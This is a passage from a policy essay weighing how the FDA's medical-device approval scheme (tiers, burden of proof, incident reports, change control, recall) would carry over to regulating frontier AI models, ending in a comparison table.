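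Withdrawing a hosted model may also only delay access to its abilities. In August 2026 The Decoder reported on AISI tests in which models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber ability. According to AISI, the gap had been six to ten months in 2025. If the latest lag held, a model with published weights and GPT-6 Astra's abilities would appear between about January and April 2027, though AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether such models will match the latest jumps. These models can also be very cheap to run. A range test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the two were not equally capable.

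A few months could still be valuable if companies used them to fix their software. But published weights can't be recalled, so the case for requiring approval is much stronger for them than for a hosted release.

### The best case for the template

The best argument for copying the device classes is still that they match oversight to risk. The experts behind the EU's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which is still few people to examine every advanced model in Europe. With tiers, PumpCheck's maker might screen its customers and pass one standard test, while the regulator concentrated on Heron 5.

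The burden of proof matters most when a developer is unsure of a model's rating, as OpenAI was about the "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. Under the default for new devices, that doubt alone would have put the model in the top tier. Developers would have a practical reason to cooperate with the regulator. *Certified Safe* notes that a frontier model falls behind within about a year, so a developer that deceived the regulator would soon need its approval again.

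Incident reports may work better for hosted models than for devices, because the developer can search its own records for similar cases. The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure, whereas a device company usually has 30 days to report an injury. *Certified Safe* proposes collecting reports of near misses too, which is sensible because a regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to learn from. Reporting still depends on the developer noticing the problem, and a developer will learn little about what people do with weights it has published.

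Agreeing on changes in advance would help with urgent repairs. If researchers discovered a new jailbreak on Friday, the developer should be able to block it that weekend and rerun a fixed set of tests, as a change control plan allows for medical software. The plan shouldn't cover a retrained model with greater abilities.

Finally, the FDA can move a device to a lower class as people learn to control its risks. AI models would need to move between tiers in both directions, and much faster. If banks and power companies fixed the flaws that Heron 5 could exploit, its developer could ask for a lower tier. If someone published a tool that doubled the model's success rate, the regulator should be able to move the model to a higher tier at once.

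| Feature of the device scheme | Result | What it would mean for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing | Carries over | Covers developers and their models, including models in internal use |
| Burden of proof on the maker | Carries over | A new dangerous ability starts in the top tier |
| Reports of harm | Carries over | Shorter deadlines, with near misses included |
| Pre-agreed changes | Carries over in part | Suits safeguard repairs with fixed tests, not new abilities |
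| Tiers based on stakes and knowledge | Needs change | Compute triggers testing, and the results set the tier |
| Comparison with a predicate | Needs change | A fixed hazard limit and periodic full reviews |
| Clinical trials | Needs change | Tests with and without safeguards, then a monitored staged release |
| Weighing benefit against risk | Needs change | A separate limit on danger to outsiders |
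| Review times | Need change | Tests agreed during training, with long reviews only for large jumps |
| Movement between classes | Needs change | Weeks instead of years, and upwards as well as downwards |
| Intended use as a sorting rule | Fails | Review who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards |
| Sale as the trigger | Fails | Review before internal use |
| Recall | Works for hosted models, fails for published weights | Approval before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model |
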